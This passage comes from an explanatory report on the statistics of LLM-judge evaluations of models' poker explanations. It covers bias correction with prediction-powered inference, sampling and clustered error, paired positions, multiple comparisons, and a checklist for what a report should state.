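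Perfect agreement on the labelled traces causes a different problem, because the method then treats the judge as flawless. The 20 perfect scores that Dai and colleagues used to check their judge would produce a correction of zero with no uncertainty. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per condition, one that the judge scores a level too high and one that it scores a level too low.

Scores need correcting even when overall agreement is good. In one of Arawjo's examples, a panel of six judges scored 860 essays on four topics by students learning English, and had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained raters. The panel's raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The panel had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06. With 30 labelled essays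 per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). A similar bias between two poker models could make one rank above the other when they are equally good.

Prediction-powered inference can't correct every comparison. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.2 points when the true lead was 4.8, which fell outside the 95% interval (9.0 to 19.5). With a judge this poor, the estimate depends mostly on the labelled sample, so any peculiarity in that sample affects the result.

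### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, scores depend on which traces the researcher happens to grade. In Leduc, for example, Dai and colleagues scored GPT-4.1-mini 0.17 points above o4-mini on factual alignment, using 20 traces per model and reporting no error bars. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across traces, the standard error of each average is 0.5/√20 = 0.11, and the standard error of the gap is √(0.11² + 0.11²) = 0.16. The gap is about one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.48. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.17, the researchers would need about 136 traces per model.

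Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

#### Decisions from the same hand

Treating related items as independent is one cause of overconfidence. A player who misreads its cards before the flop may repeat the mistake on every later street, so four faulty traces from that hand could reflect a single error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups of related items. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

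If every hand has k graded decisions and any two scores from the same hand have a correlation of c, the variance of the average score is 1 + (k − 1) × c times what it would be if the scores were independent. With 50 hands, four decisions per hand and a correlation of 0.4, that factor is 2.2, so the 200 traces give about as precise an average as 91 independent ones. Grading one decision from each of 200 hands would give a much more precise average with the same number of judge calls.

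Resampling whole hands, as described earlier, also accounts for this correlation, but it needs many hands. In Arawjo's simulations, most resampling methods gave intervals that were too narrow with fewer than 100 items, while classical significance tests controlled false positives. For a small study, it is safer to average the scores within each hand and run an ordinary t-test on those averages.

#### The same positions for every model

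Some poker decisions are harder to explain than others, so a model can score higher because it faced easier ones. Dealing every model the same cards, as Dai and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this, because a model that folds before the flop never has to explain a difficult decision on the river. Researchers should give every model the same fixed set of positions. A model would never have reached some of these positions by its own play, so the results show how it explains those decisions, not its typical output.

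Using the same positions also reduces noise, because the researcher can subtract one model's score from the other's at each position. Miller gives the variance of the average difference:

variance of the gap = (variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B) / number of positions

If both models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, testing the models on the same 20 positions instead of separate sets of 20 lowers the standard error of the difference between their mean scores from 0.16 to 0.11. Detecting a gap of 0.17 would then take about 68 positions instead of 136. Experts should label both models' traces at the same randomly chosen positions, so that the researcher can apply prediction-powered inference to the differences in score.

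#### Many comparisons

Dai and colleagues scored five models on three criteria in two games. Five models make ten pairs, so there are 60 possible comparisons. Even if all the models were equally good, testing each comparison at the usual 5% level would produce about three false differences on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before he corrected for the number of tests, and three did afterwards.

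The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For a ranking, researchers can also report the range of places each model might hold. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) calculates this range from human preferences and a judge's predictions.

### What a report should state

The following list combines the recommendations of Arawjo, Fiedler and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* with what card games require:

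- **The claim:** which quality the score measures, and whether the claim is about the written explanation or how the model chose its action.
- **The players:** exact model versions, prompts, settings and tools.
- **The positions:** the game, stack sizes and rules, how the researchers chose the positions, and whether every model faced the same ones.
- **The counts:** the number of hands, decisions and traces per model, and how many times the judge graded each trace.
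- **The judge:** its exact version, full prompt, rubric and settings, what information it saw, and whether it comes from the same family as any player.
- **Unreadable grades:** how many there were for each model, and what the program did with them.
- **The reference labels:** who supplied them, how often the experts agreed, and which ranges and bet sizes the solver assumed.
- **The labelled sample:** how the researchers drew it, how many sound and faulty traces it contains for each model, and confirmation that nobody used it to tune the judge.
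- **The judge's errors:** for each model, the share of sound and faulty traces it passes, or its correlation with the experts on a graded scale, with intervals.
- **Bias tests:** how much scores changed with length, jargon and the choice of judge.
- **Raw and corrected scores:** both sets, with the name of the correction method.
- **Uncertainty:** 95% intervals that include error from the labelled sample and treat decisions from one hand as related.
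- **Comparisons:** the gap between models at the same positions, with its interval, the number of comparisons made, and any adjustment for that number.
- **The data:** every trace with its position, action, judge grade and reference label, so that others can recalculate the results.
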